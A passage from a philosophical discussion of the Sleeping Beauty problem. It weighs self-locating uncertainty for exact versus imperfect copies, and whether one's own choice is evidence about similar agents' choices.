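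The proposal also fits some cases better than others. On tails, Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's Beauty both exist, so a full description of the world would still leave her unsure which she is. With exact copies, a full description would settle what she chooses, because it would include whether all the copies buy or all refuse. Her uncertainty is then about which world is actual, or about mathematics. With imperfect copies, one might buy while the other refuses. She could then know that exactly one of them buys without knowing whether she is the one, which is self-locating uncertainty in the ordinary sense.

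Even there, it is unclear how the proposal would help her choose. If 900 of 1,000 similar people buy, she might reasonably put her own chance of buying at 90 per cent. Hofstadter's friend Scott Buresh made a similar estimate, but like him, she would still have to decide whether her own choice was evidence about the others' choices.
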